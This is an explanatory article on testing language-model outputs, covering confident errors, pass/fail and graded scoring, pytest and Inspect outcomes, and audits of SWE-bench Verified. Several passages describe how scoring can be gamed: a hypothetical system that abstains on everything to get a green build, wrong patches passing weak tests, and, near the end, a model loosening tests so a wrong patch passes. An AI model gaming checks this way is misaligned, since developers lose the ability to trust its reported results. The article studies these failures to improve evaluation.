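# Pass/fail tests, graded scores and confidently wrong model outputs

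## What a test records and what a confident error is

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking that it behaves as intended. Testers usually record each result as a pass or a fail, which is often enough for a program that computes a price or a date. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer in ordinary prose and can give fluent, confident answers that are false. A pass/fail record describes these errors poorly. A false answer is recorded as a fail if the check catches the error, just as "I don't know" would be, and as a pass if the check misses it.

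People who build tests and benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks that developers use to compare models) have responded by adding outcome categories, deducting points for errors, and designing marking schemes that weigh one fault against another. These methods all rest on a few ideas from testing ordinary code.

### A test of ordinary code

A test has four parts, as Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, set them out: an input, the program under test, the output, and the test oracle, which is whatever decides whether the output is correct. Their example is a small function called isLeapYear, which should return true for a leap year. A year is a leap year if it divides by 4, except that years dividing by 100 are not, unless they also divide by 400. A programmer who remembered only the first part of the rule might write this in the language Python:

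```python
def isLeapYear(year):
    return year % 4 == 0

assert isLeapYear(2024) == True
assert isLeapYear(1900) == False
```

The percent sign gives the remainder of a division, so the function returns True for every year divisible by 4. The last two lines are assertions, statements about the output that make the test fail if they are false. The assertion about 2024 holds, but the one about 1900 fails because 1900 is divisible by 4 and the function wrongly returns True. If the programmer had tested only 2024, the faulty function would have passed. The oracle is the expected value at the end of each line, which came from someone who knew which years are leap years.

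For many programs, nobody has an expected output to check against. Testers call this the oracle problem. In a classic 1982 paper on the problem, *On Testing Non-testable Programs*, the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if working out the right output is possible in theory but too difficult in practice. The plainest example is a program written to find an answer nobody yet has.

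In 2015 Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, surveyed the research that had grown up around the difficulty, and their definitions are still useful. A test oracle, in their account, is a function from observed behaviour to true or false, and a partial one: for some behaviour it may give no verdict at all. They also allow a probabilistic oracle, which returns a number between 0 and 1. To say how good an oracle is, they compare it with an imaginary one, the ground truth, that always gives the right verdict. Write D(a) for "the oracle accepts behaviour a" and G(a) for "behaviour a really is correct". Then:

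- an oracle is sound if D(a) implies G(a), so that everything it passes is correct;
- an oracle is complete if G(a) implies D(a), so that it passes everything correct.

Test oracles cannot in general be both sound and complete. Some need no description of the right answer because they look for faults, such as a crash, that are obvious whatever the program is for. Barr and colleagues call these oracles implicit. When no automatic oracle is adequate, a person decides whether the test passed.

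### Why free text is harder

A language model asked whether 1900 was a leap year could correctly reply "No", "1900 was not a leap year" or "February 1900 had 28 days". A programmer might write a test that requires the reply to contain the words "not a leap year". This test rejects two of the three correct replies, so it is not complete. It is not sound either, because it accepts the wrong reply "Many people think 1900 was not a leap year, but it was, since 4 divides 1900." Adding more phrases to the test changes which replies it misjudges but doesn't fix the problem.

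Assertions are harder to write for more complex tasks. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) discusses agents, which are language models that use software tools and work through many steps. An agent may give different but equally acceptable responses to the same request, and a product manager and an engineer may differ on what is acceptable. An assertion has to allow for this variation and still catch real failures.

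A false answer can read just like a true one. Changing a name or a number, or inserting a "not", can turn a correct sentence into an equally fluent wrong one. Some researchers make test material this way, and *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) points out that this provides an oracle without extra work, because whoever altered the answer still has the original. An answer that a model composed by itself has no such original. Checking it can mean redoing the work, or reading it with enough care and knowledge to judge its meaning. Implicit oracles don't help either, because a false sentence doesn't cause a crash.

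Testers can avoid the expense by giving the job to another language model. Mughal and Bilal note that a model can write the assertions or serve as the oracle itself, reading the output and giving a verdict. They review 83 studies of language models as testers of ordinary software. In just over half, the verdict isn't based on a specification (an explicit description of what the program should do), so there is little to support it if someone disputes it. Some of these systems rely only on what the model learned in training. That is a questionable basis for checking another model's facts, which that model may have learned wrongly from similar text.

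### Correctness, expressed confidence and severity

People who complain that a model "hallucinates" tend to conflate whether an answer is right, how sure it sounds, and how much harm it does if wrong. A test can measure any one of these without the others. An answer is correct if it matches the facts. Its expressed confidence comes from the wording, or from a percentage the model gives on request, and may differ from the probability the model computes internally. The severity of an error depends on what happens when somebody acts on it.

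A confident error is a wrong output stated fluently and without any sign of doubt. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings, Claude described a closed-end fund traded in New York, and DeepSeek opened with "Of course!" before naming a "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots said it did not know or asked where the user had seen the letters.

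In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured how often models give wrong answers without hedging. They put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They asked each question once in full and once with its key reference missing, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two raters marked whether each answer was right and whether it contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might". Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge.

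The models hedged more when they were wrong, in 24.7% of wrong answers against 11.1% of right ones, but this would not have helped a reader much in telling them apart. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%. On a measure of how well the wording separates right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, hedging scored 0.56. These figures may somewhat understate how often the models hedge, because the instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" could discourage hedging, and mild qualifiers such as "likely" did not count as hedges. Only 2.1% of the wrong answers used emphatic words like "definitely", so the typical confident error is a plain declarative sentence.

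Readers tend to trust confident wording. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people relied on answers with phrases of certainty about 65% of the time on average. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) reports that longer explanations raised users' confidence even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Both studies used models that are now old, but the habit they describe is one of readers.

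Errors also differ in severity. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, inventing the expansion of an acronym does less harm than inventing the number of people a lift can carry. Wang (2026) tried to measure such differences in *ERRORQUAKE* by scoring the answers of 21 open-weight models from 0 (correct) to 4 (fabrication). Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, had the same error rate, 0.586. Wang then fitted a curve to each model's errors, using the one seismologists use for earthquakes, in which the number of events of at least a given size shrinks by a constant factor with every step up the scale. In the upper part of the scale, that factor was about 4.5 per point for DeepSeek-V3.2 and about 13 for Ministral-14B, so DeepSeek-V3.2's errors became rarer much more slowly as severity increased. The scoring is partly unreliable, since the judging models agreed only modestly on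 individual answers and the ranking of models changed a great deal when Wang merged the scale into fewer levels.

Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, examined 500 answers from five models to 100 questions about orthodontics. They found at least one unsupported element in 449 answers (89.8%), very often a citation they could not verify, but classified only 65 (13.0%) as containing something that could change a patient's treatment. Neither figure describes everyday use, because the questions were a stress test and 45 of them named a product, protocol or paper that does not exist.

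In *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance*, OpenAI's o3 made the fewest errors, 17, of which 11 were harmful. Mistral Large made 114, of which 37 were harmful. A wrong answer from o3 was therefore about twice as likely to be harmful, though patients were still safer with o3 because it made fewer harmful errors in total.

Severity is hard to separate from confidence. Wang reserves the top of the severity scale for the "confident assertion of invented information". Allaf and Ozcan's coding rules keep an answer about an invented protocol out of the clinical tier if the answer contains a hedge. This is reasonable, since a hedge may stop a clinician from acting. But an improved score on such a scale doesn't show whether a model's errors have become less dangerous or only better hedged.

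### Abstentions, grades and judges

An abstention is a reply that declines to answer, such as "I don't know". Sadi and colleagues also count a reply that only asks for missing information. Under binary grading, an output scores 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. Kalai and colleagues define a grader as binary if its only scores are 0 and 1 and every abstention receives 0. An abstention therefore scores the same as a confident error, so guessing instead of abstaining can raise the score but not lower it.

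People tend to treat an answer that is "not right" as "wrong", even when they have agreed not to. The marking rules of Sadi and colleagues had a separate category for abstentions, but in the sample of factual answers that both raters marked, both marked as incorrect all 19 replies that only asked for the missing information. The raters agreed on 92.5% of that sample, and this close agreement hid the mistake because both were making it. A later audit moved 247 replies in the whole set to the abstention category.

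Many outputs have no single right answer, so a tester may grade each one against a rubric, which is a list of criteria, often weighted. A language model that does the grading is called a model judge. *Your mental model for AI testing*, a guide for web developers from Google's Chrome for Developers, describes an application that invents a motto and a colour palette for a company. Ordinary code can check that the motto is short enough and that the colours contrast by at least 4.5 to 1. Whether the motto suits the brand is a matter of judgement, so in the guide's example a model judge grades that using a rubric. The developer can have the judge return either pass or fail or a mark from one to five, which records more of the judgement.

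### Two systems and 100 questions

To compare scoring rules, suppose two systems with the same knowledge take the same 100-question test. System A always answers, while System B answers only when it is fairly sure and otherwise says "I don't know". Assume that every wrong answer from either system is a confident error.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| System B | 55 | 10 | 35 |
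| System B, had it guessed instead of abstaining | 60 | 40 | 0 |

A and B have "the same knowledge" in the sense that B would have matched A's result exactly if it had guessed on the 35 questions it declined, getting 5 right and 30 wrong (last row). The systems differ only in what they do when unsure. A answers every question, and 40% of its answers are false. B answers 65 questions and gets 10 of them wrong, about 15%, but the user has to look elsewhere for the other 35 answers. Binary grading still scores A higher, at 60 to B's 55.

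Real models produce the same pattern. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older model is two points ahead on accuracy alone. Unlike A and B, these models may differ in what they know as well as in when they abstain, so the 49-point gap in their error rates doesn't isolate the effect of abstaining.

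## Ordinary test runners: pass, fail, error and skip

A test runner is a program that runs a set of tests and reports an outcome for each. Most software projects already have one, so developers who add a language model to a product can use it to test the model's replies. Runners also report outcomes other than pass and fail, such as error and skip, and one of these might suit a confidently wrong reply or an abstention.

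### The outcomes

pytest, a widely used runner for Python, has six outcomes. Its documentation shows them all in a file of six tests, for which the runner prints `.FEsxX`, one character per test.

| Character | Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| . | passed | The test ran and every assertion held |
| F | failed | An assertion was false, or the test stopped with some other exception |
| E | error | The code that prepares the test broke, so the test itself never ran |
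| s | skipped | The test did not run because something it needs was missing |
| x | xfailed | The test failed, as its author had predicted |
| X | xpassed | The test passed, although its author had predicted a failure |

Programmers typically skip a test because it is running on the wrong operating system or a database is unavailable, according to pytest's *How to use skip and xfail*. They predict a failure when they know of an unfixed bug.

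After the run, pytest returns a single number, the exit code, to the program that started it. This is often a build server, which assembles each new version of the software and rejects it if the tests fail. According to pytest's *Exit codes*, 0 means that all tests passed, 1 that some failed and 5 that pytest found no tests. Skipped, xfailed and xpassed tests leave the code at 0 by default. Programmers call a build with exit code 0 green and a rejected one red.

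The split between failures and errors goes back to the first of the xUnit frameworks, a family of test runners for different programming languages. Kent Beck (2025), in *Separate Failed Assertions from Unexpected Exceptions?*, recalls making the split "without much thought" when he wrote that framework. He and Erich Gamma then copied it into JUnit, the runner for Java. In JUnit, a failure is a problem that the programmer anticipated and checked for with an assertion, while an error is one that nobody anticipated, such as a program reading past the end of a list. pytest instead separates the two by where the problem occurs. Its example file has the line `assert 0`, which is always false, in one test and in the setup for another, and pytest reports a failure for the first test and an error for the second.

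The POSIX 1003.3 standard defines five test outcomes: PASS, FAIL, UNRESOLVED, UNTESTED and UNSUPPORTED. DejaGnu, a test framework from the GNU free-software project, follows the standard and adds expected failures and unexpected passes. DejaGnu's *Output States* describes an unexpected pass as "a pleasant kind of failure". UNTESTED is a placeholder for a test that nobody has finished writing, and UNSUPPORTED means the machine lacks something the test needs. UNRESOLVED means the framework could not tell whether the test passed, so a person must inspect the output and change the result to PASS or FAIL before the run counts as finished.

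UNRESOLVED comes closest to what a tester of language models needs, because it covers cases where the oracle has no verdict. However, it records the tester's doubt rather than the model's. Together, these outcomes show whether the test ran, whether something crashed, whether the assertion held and whether anyone expected that result, but not how the program presented a wrong answer. A false statement and an "I don't know" can both produce an F. pytest prints the reply beneath a failed assertion, shortened if it is long, so a person who reads the log can tell the two apart, but a build server that checks only the exit code can't.

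### One false answer and three assertions

Suppose a developer asks a chatbot "What is the capital of Australia?" and stores its answer in a variable called `reply`. Here are three ways to test it:

```python
def test_exact():
    assert reply == "Canberra"

def test_keyword():
    assert "Canberra" in reply

def test_format():
    assert 0 < len(reply) <= 100
```

The format test checks only that the reply is not empty and has at most 100 characters. Four possible replies give these outcomes:

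| Reply | Exact | Keyword | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | pass | pass | pass |
| "The capital of Australia is Canberra." | fail | pass | pass |
| "The capital is Sydney. Canberra is only the seat of the High Court." | fail | pass | pass |
| "I don't know." | fail | fail | pass |

The exact test rejects the false answer about Sydney, but it records the same failure for a correct sentence and the abstention. The keyword test rejects only "I don't know" and, like the earlier phrase test for the leap year, accepts a false answer that contains the right words.

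Frameworks built for language models include a ready-made keyword test. In Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, the function includes() looks for the expected answer anywhere in the output. The source code in Inspect's *Custom Scorers* returns only "correct" or "incorrect", so it would mark the reply about Sydney correct.

There is little evidence of how people test such products in practice, but what exists fits this pattern. *Testing the Untestable?* (Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues, 2025) studied 21 teams of students on a third-year university course. Each team built and deployed an application based on a language model, such as a meal planner or a digital wardrobe. The students wrote individual reports on their testing as part of their final evaluation, and the researchers analysed all 99. ChatGPT picked out and labelled the relevant passages, and two researchers checked every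 label.

Most teams combined several methods. The most common was exploratory testing, in which a person tries various prompts and looks at the results. Some students also wrote automated tests. One used pytest to check that the output was "consistent and well formatted". Another reported that unit tests, which check one small part of a program at a time, "were not effective for LLM features" because the same input could produce different outputs. Magalhaes and colleagues conclude that conventional assertions could not reliably detect invented content, such as when one project's model listed ingredients that were not in the user's photograph. Teams found such errors mostly by trying the application themselves or getting comments from users.

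The researchers advise developers to write assertions about the structure of an output and to allow for manual review. Structural assertions cope with varied wording, but the reply about Sydney would pass them, so manual review has to catch confident errors. The participants were students on a single course, and professional teams may do better.

### Abstentions as failures and as skips

The 100 questions from the earlier comparison of Systems A and B can be treated as 100 tests, assuming the assertions judge every answer correctly. If an abstention counts as a failure, A passes 60 tests and B passes 55, the same totals as under binary grading. Both builds fail, because one failed test is enough to fail a build.

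The tester can instead have each test call `pytest.skip()` when the system abstains. B's record is then 55 passed, 10 failed and 35 skipped, against 60 passed and 40 failed for A. These records describe both systems fairly, but the method is easy to exploit. A System Z that replied "I don't know" to everything would have 100 skipped tests and no failures, so its build would be green.

Programmers normally use skips for conditions outside the program, such as a missing database. When an abstention triggers a skip, the system under test controls which tests count.

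Python's maintainers have had to decide whether a run that skips every test should succeed. In *3.12 starts to return an error*, a developer who posts as fishy described a file of 11 tests, all of them skipped. Python 3.11's built-in test runner had printed "OK" for it, but version 3.12 treated it as an error. In January 2024 the maintainers stopped treating such runs as errors. According to the note on that change, CPython's *GH-113661*, the error was meant to detect runs in which the runner had found no tests. The change is sensible when a programmer has chosen to skip the tests, but it also gives System Z its green build.

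A developer who knows that the model gets a question wrong can mark the test as an expected failure. The build then passes, though users still get the false answer. If a later version of the model improves by replying "I don't know" instead, the test still fails as expected and pytest prints the same x.

### Running the same test many times

Ordinary code usually gives the same output for the same input, so one run of a test is enough. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so its output can vary between runs. Huo and colleagues compare this to flaky tests, which pass in one run and fail in the next although the program hasn't changed. After a single failure, a developer may be unable to tell whether the cause is a real defect, random sampling or a fault in the environment.

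One remedy is to run each test n times and count the passes, c. The pass rate, c/n, estimates p, the probability that a single run passes. Testers also use two figures for a group of k runs:

- **pass@k** is the probability that at least one of the k runs passes. NVIDIA gives the standard formula, 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n.
- **all-k-pass** is the probability that every one of the k runs passes. Microsoft's *Scoring Functions* estimates it as p multiplied by itself k times, or p^k.

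A developer who publishes only one figure can make the same test results look very good or very bad. Suppose a test passes in three runs out of eight, a plain pass rate of 37.5%. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight runs, and 5 of those choices contain only failures, so the estimated chance that at least one of four runs passes (pass@4) is 1 − 5/70, or about 93%. The estimated chance that all four pass is (3/8)^4, or about 2%.

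pass@k suits tasks in which someone can recognise a good attempt and discard the rest, as with a program that has its own tests. A person who asks a chatbot a factual question usually gets one answer and has no means of choosing. Microsoft recommends all-k-pass for the question "can I rely on this in production?" and gives the example of a test that passes 80% of the time. Its chance of passing five times in a row is only 33%.

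Two models with the same pass rate on 100 questions can differ greatly on the other figures:

| | Pass rate | pass@5 | All 5 pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each question right in 80% of runs | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |
| 80 questions always right, 20 always wrong | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Repeating a test shows how much a model's results vary, but it does not expose an error that the model makes every time. On the 20 questions that the model in the bottom row always gets wrong, it gives the same false answer in all five runs. An assertion that catches the error does so on the first run, while one that misses it, as the keyword test missed the answer about Sydney, passes all five times and gives an all-k-pass of 100%.

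Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right. Checking for it can catch fabrications that change from run to run, such as a different made-up date each time. But a student in the study by Magalhaes and colleagues reported that the team's application at first suggested "the same outfit every single time", whatever the prompt, and a consistency test would have given it a perfect score.

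Frameworks also differ in how they combine repeated runs. Inspect averages the scores by default, according to its *Scoring Metrics*, and the alternatives include pass@k, all-k-pass and the most common score. If the tester chooses the most common score, a question that the model answers falsely in two out of five runs counts as right. lm-evaluation-harness uses only the first run unless the tester changes the setting, according to its *scoring and metrics*.

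### Extra grades

Some tools add grades to pass and fail. llmtest (2026), a package that extends the test runner of the programming language Go, has the verdicts PASS (1), PARTIAL (0.5) and FAIL (0). Checks made by ordinary code, such as a search for a word, can only pass or fail. A model judge gives PARTIAL verdicts by applying the developer's criterion.

Go's test runner has no partial outcome, so llmtest applies a threshold. In version 0.0.1 the threshold is 1 by default, so a PARTIAL verdict does not pass. Lowering it to 0.5 lets PARTIAL pass. Either setting can mislead, because "partially met" covers both an answer that leaves something out and an answer that is complete except for one invented figure, which is usually more dangerous.

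The package also skips all its tests unless the developer sets the variable LLMTEST to 1, so that nobody runs them by accident. If nobody sets it on the build server, the build can pass without testing the model.

Inspect's four standard grades are correct, incorrect, partial and no-answer, which by default convert to 1, 0, 0.5 and 0. Inspect's *Scoring Policy* reserves no-answer for cases in which the model produced nothing to grade, such as an empty reply or a refusal that the scoring function detected. If a tester writes a scoring function that also grades "I don't know" as no-answer, System B receives 55 corrects, 10 incorrects and 35 no-answers.

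The headline accuracy doesn't distinguish incorrect answers from no-answers, because Inspect's default method of combining runs converts both grades to 0, even when there was only one run. A's accuracy is 0.60 and B's is 0.55, the same as under binary grading. A tester who wants to keep the grades can ask for the frequency of each one, which Inspect calculates from the original scores.

Inspect keeps no-answers in the denominator, so System Z gets an accuracy of 0 and gains nothing by abstaining. It leaves out only cases where scoring failed. In the documentation's example, one answer is right, one is wrong, the scoring code crashes on a third, and a model judge returns an unreadable verdict on a fourth. Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5, based on the first two. If it also left out abstentions, B would score 55 out of 65, or 85%, and a system that answered one easy question and declined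 the other 99 would score 100%.

Each score in Inspect can also carry a reason. The standard reasons include a refusal, an empty reply and an invalid format, but not a confidently wrong answer. The field accepts any text, so testers can add their own reasons, but they still need an oracle that can recognise such an answer.

### Reducing the grades to a yes or no

A build server works with pass or fail results, so using graded scores there means converting them to one or the other. An example pass rate in Inspect's documentation counts every answer that scores at least 0.5, so a partly correct answer counts as much as a fully correct one.

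The choice of rule can also reverse the ranking of the systems. This table applies four rules to the same results:

| Rule for a green build | System A | System B | System Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures, with abstentions as failures | red | red | red |
| No failures, with abstentions as skips | red | red | green |
| At least 58% right | green | red | red |
| At least 50% right and at most 15% wrong | red | green | red |

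A rule that allows no failures works for ordinary code, but it is very strict for a language model. A model with a 99% chance of answering each question correctly has only a 37% chance of answering 100 questions without an error. The rule about 58% tolerates failures but counts a false answer and an abstention the same way, so it favours A. Only the rule with separate limits for right and wrong answers accepts B and rejects both A and Z. A tester can apply that rule only if the two counts are still separate when they make the decision.

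Someone also has to choose those limits, which means deciding how many abstentions to accept in order to avoid one wrong answer. The limit on wrong answers covers only the errors that the assertions catch.

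## SWE-bench Verified: when wrong code passes its tests

The case for pass/fail grading is strongest in programming, because a computer can run the code a language model writes and grade it on what it does rather than on how the model describes it. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, works this way. OpenAI published it in August 2024, and developers came to routinely report their new models' scores on it. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026, partly because its tests were rejecting correct solutions.

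### How the benchmark works

Each task comes from one of 12 open-source projects written in Python. Someone had reported a problem, called an issue, and a developer had fixed it in a pull request, which is a set of changes offered to the project for inclusion. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write its own changes, called a patch. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two groups of tests that decide the result, neither of which the model sees:

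- fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once someone has fixed the issue;
- pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, and detect damage to features that already worked.

A patch counts as correct only if every test passes, so the grading is binary. A model that changes nothing gets 0 because the fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code.

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, had 2,294 tasks. Some had tests that rejected correct fixes or descriptions too vague to act on, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers per task, and kept 500. OpenAI says the resulting set gave "a strong signal of capability progress". Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many AI benchmarks, argued in an early review that the set-up was realistic because a model gets what a project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, would see.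 According to its *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI cuts off network access and deletes the project's later history to stop models from looking up the human fix.

The tests are still an oracle, and in Barr and colleagues' terms they can be incomplete, rejecting a correct patch, or unsound, accepting a wrong one.

### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the audited tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix did not need, and in 18.8%, they checked for features that the description did not mention. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

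One task comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task is to make a diagram-drawing feature read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who fixed the issue wrote a function named `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. The issue doesn't mention the name, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests check its behavior. In another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, the original pull request fixed three issues. The tests cover all three, but the benchmark's description covers only one.

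The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, where faulty tests are likely to be concentrated. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. That is still more than the 5–10% error rate Epoch AI once estimated, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". A model that failed those 82 tasks and solved all the others would score about 84%. The best published score had reached 80.9%, so little room remained for genuine improvement to show.

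METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a lower figure from a smaller check. Maintainers looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one of the issues. The two results are compatible because OpenAI's reviewers asked whether a task's tests could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged patches written by models, many of which failed because they were wrong.

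OpenAI's other reason for dropping the benchmark was contamination: models had seen the tasks and their solutions in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question models from three companies about the benchmark, and all of them could reproduce the human fix or specific wording from some of the tasks. Contamination and overly strict tests make each other worse, because when a test requires a name that nobody could work out from the issue, a model can pass by remembering the answer but not by reasoning well.

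OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. This time the reviewers also looked for tests that let incomplete fixes pass. Human engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and an automated review did so in 4.1%. The February audit was poorly suited to finding such tests because it started from tasks that a model kept failing, and a test that accepts incomplete fixes makes a task easier to pass.

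### Wrong patches that pass

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) collected the passing patches of three coding tools and first ran all of each project's tests on them. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can break something elsewhere unnoticed. In the fuller run, 7.8% of the patches failed.

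The researchers then looked for errors that none of the developers' tests would catch. They had a language model compare each passing patch with the developers' fix and write tests that would pass on one and fail on the other. In these tests, 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the developers' fix.

One such patch concerns SymPy's code for points in a plane. A point may not have imaginary coordinates (multiples of the square root of −1), and the program is supposed to raise an error if someone tries to create one. The issue was that, with a setting called `evaluate` turned off, the program raised this error for ordinary points as well. Here are simplified versions of the original check, the fix from a tool called CodeStory and the developers' fix:

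```python
# Original
if any(im(c) for c in coords):
    raise ValueError(...)

# CodeStory
if evaluate and any(im(c) for c in coords):
    raise ValueError(...)

# Developers
if any(im(c).is_zero is False for c in coords):
    raise ValueError(...)
```

The function `im` extracts the imaginary part of a number. With `evaluate` off, it returns an unevaluated expression that Python treats as true even when its value is zero. The developers' version asks explicitly whether the imaginary part is zero. CodeStory's version skips the check whenever `evaluate` is off, which stops the false alarms and the genuine ones too:

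| With `evaluate` off | Original | CodeStory | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary point, such as (1, 2) | error (wrong) | accepted | accepted |
| Imaginary point, such as (i, 1) | error | accepted (wrong) | error |

The benchmark's tests covered the first row and not the second, so CodeStory's patch passed.

A patch that behaves differently from the developers' fix isn't necessarily wrong, since there may be several acceptable ways to behave. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) stress this point in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, an audit of 33 studies. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the differing patches by hand. Wu and colleagues report that 22 of these were certainly incorrect, 4 were correct and 51 remained uncertain. Extrapolating from the certain cases, Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong and that this raised the tools'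 scores by just over six percentage points. The true figure is higher if any of the uncertain patches were also wrong.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later study of newer systems, added tests for about half of the 500 tasks. The researchers wrote some tests to reach code that the existing tests never ran, and others to catch plausible but wrong patches that they had created. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the passing patches from the 30 leading systems. The top system dropped to fifth place, and its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, or 83 fewer solved tasks. Some of the rejected patches may have been valid, because a new test can be too strict in the way that the pylint test was. Wu and colleagues also warn against pooling rates like 11% and 20%, which come from different sets of patches and different checking methods.

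In a study by METR, four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five models and 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They would have accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a rate of 34% became an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the model patches that passed the tests.

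The maintainers' reasons for rejection ranged from poor style to breaking other code or failing to fix the issue, so the rejected half includes many patches that worked. The newest model METR tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now several generations old, and the models had one attempt with no chance to respond to comments. The maintainers also rejected almost a third of the changes that their projects had already accepted, and this inconsistency may be the more durable finding.

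### Why a passing wrong patch is a confident error

CodeStory's patch is tidy, valid Python with nothing in it to suggest doubt, so it already fits the definition of a confident error. Passing the tests makes the error harder to catch. Only fluency makes a chatbot's false sentence convincing, and a careful reader can discount that, but a passing build looks like independent evidence. A developer who sees it has less reason to read the patch closely, and a build server that merges on exit code 0 will merge the patch without review.

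That evidence is weaker still if a model also wrote the tests. Wu and colleagues point out that a model that misread an issue when writing the patch may misread it the same way when writing the test. They also describe an older case in which researchers were testing automatic repairs to the PHP interpreter, the program that runs PHP code. The repaired interpreter was used to help run its own tests, so the program being tested helped determine the results.

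Suppose a developer gives a model the faulty isLeapYear from the first section, which returns True for every year divisible by 4, and asks for tests that will detect future changes in its behaviour. The model could work out what the function returns for 1900 and write:

```python
assert isLeapYear(1900) == True
```

The test passes. When somebody later corrects the function, the test fails, and the correction looks like the mistake.

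Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. They took 145 pull requests from three Python projects (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas) and introduced small faults that the projects' own tests missed. A model saw the code before the pull request and the faulty code after it, but never the correct version. It wrote tests and had up to six turns to revise them until they passed. The researchers then ran each test on both the faulty and the correct code:

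| Kind of test | On the faulty code | On the correct code | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | fails | passes | 2.4–4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | passes | fails | 8–17% |
| Weak | passes | passes | most of the rest, together with invalid tests |
| Invalid | fails | fails | |

For every test that exposed a fault, the model wrote several fault-enforcing tests, which pass only on the faulty code. Ordinary test generators would do worse, because they keep only the tests that pass on the current code and so discard every test that reveals a fault. Charoosaei and colleagues kept the failing tests to count them. They also followed the fault-enforcing tests through the projects' later history, and 83–91% still passed only on the faulty code after several more changes. When they let the faults accumulate in one codebase, the developers' own tests detected only 14–30% of them.

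The study used artificial faults and simulated a developer who accepts tests without reading them, so its percentages may not apply to a careful team. The mechanism should still apply, because it needs only a model that infers the intended behaviour from what the code already does. Here the confident error is in the test oracle, which will give the wrong result on every later version of the code.

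### FrontierCode: would a maintainer merge it?

Cognition, a company that sells coding agents, introduced FrontierCode in June 2026, a benchmark that measures more than whether code passes tests. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each, and listed what a patch would need before they would merge it. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) divide the criteria into blockers, which a maintainer would refuse to overlook, and lesser matters such as readability. A patch that misses any blocker scores 0. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

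Ordinary tests check most of what the code does, and a model judge reviews its style and design. Other checks address faults that the audits of SWE-bench Verified exposed. A language model can adapt the tests to the names used in a patch, which would let a correct solution to the pylint task pass, but it could also loosen a test so much that a wrong patch passes. Tests written by the agent must fail on the unrepaired code. This excludes tests that pass whatever the code does, but not necessarily a test that requires a new fault in the agent's own patch.

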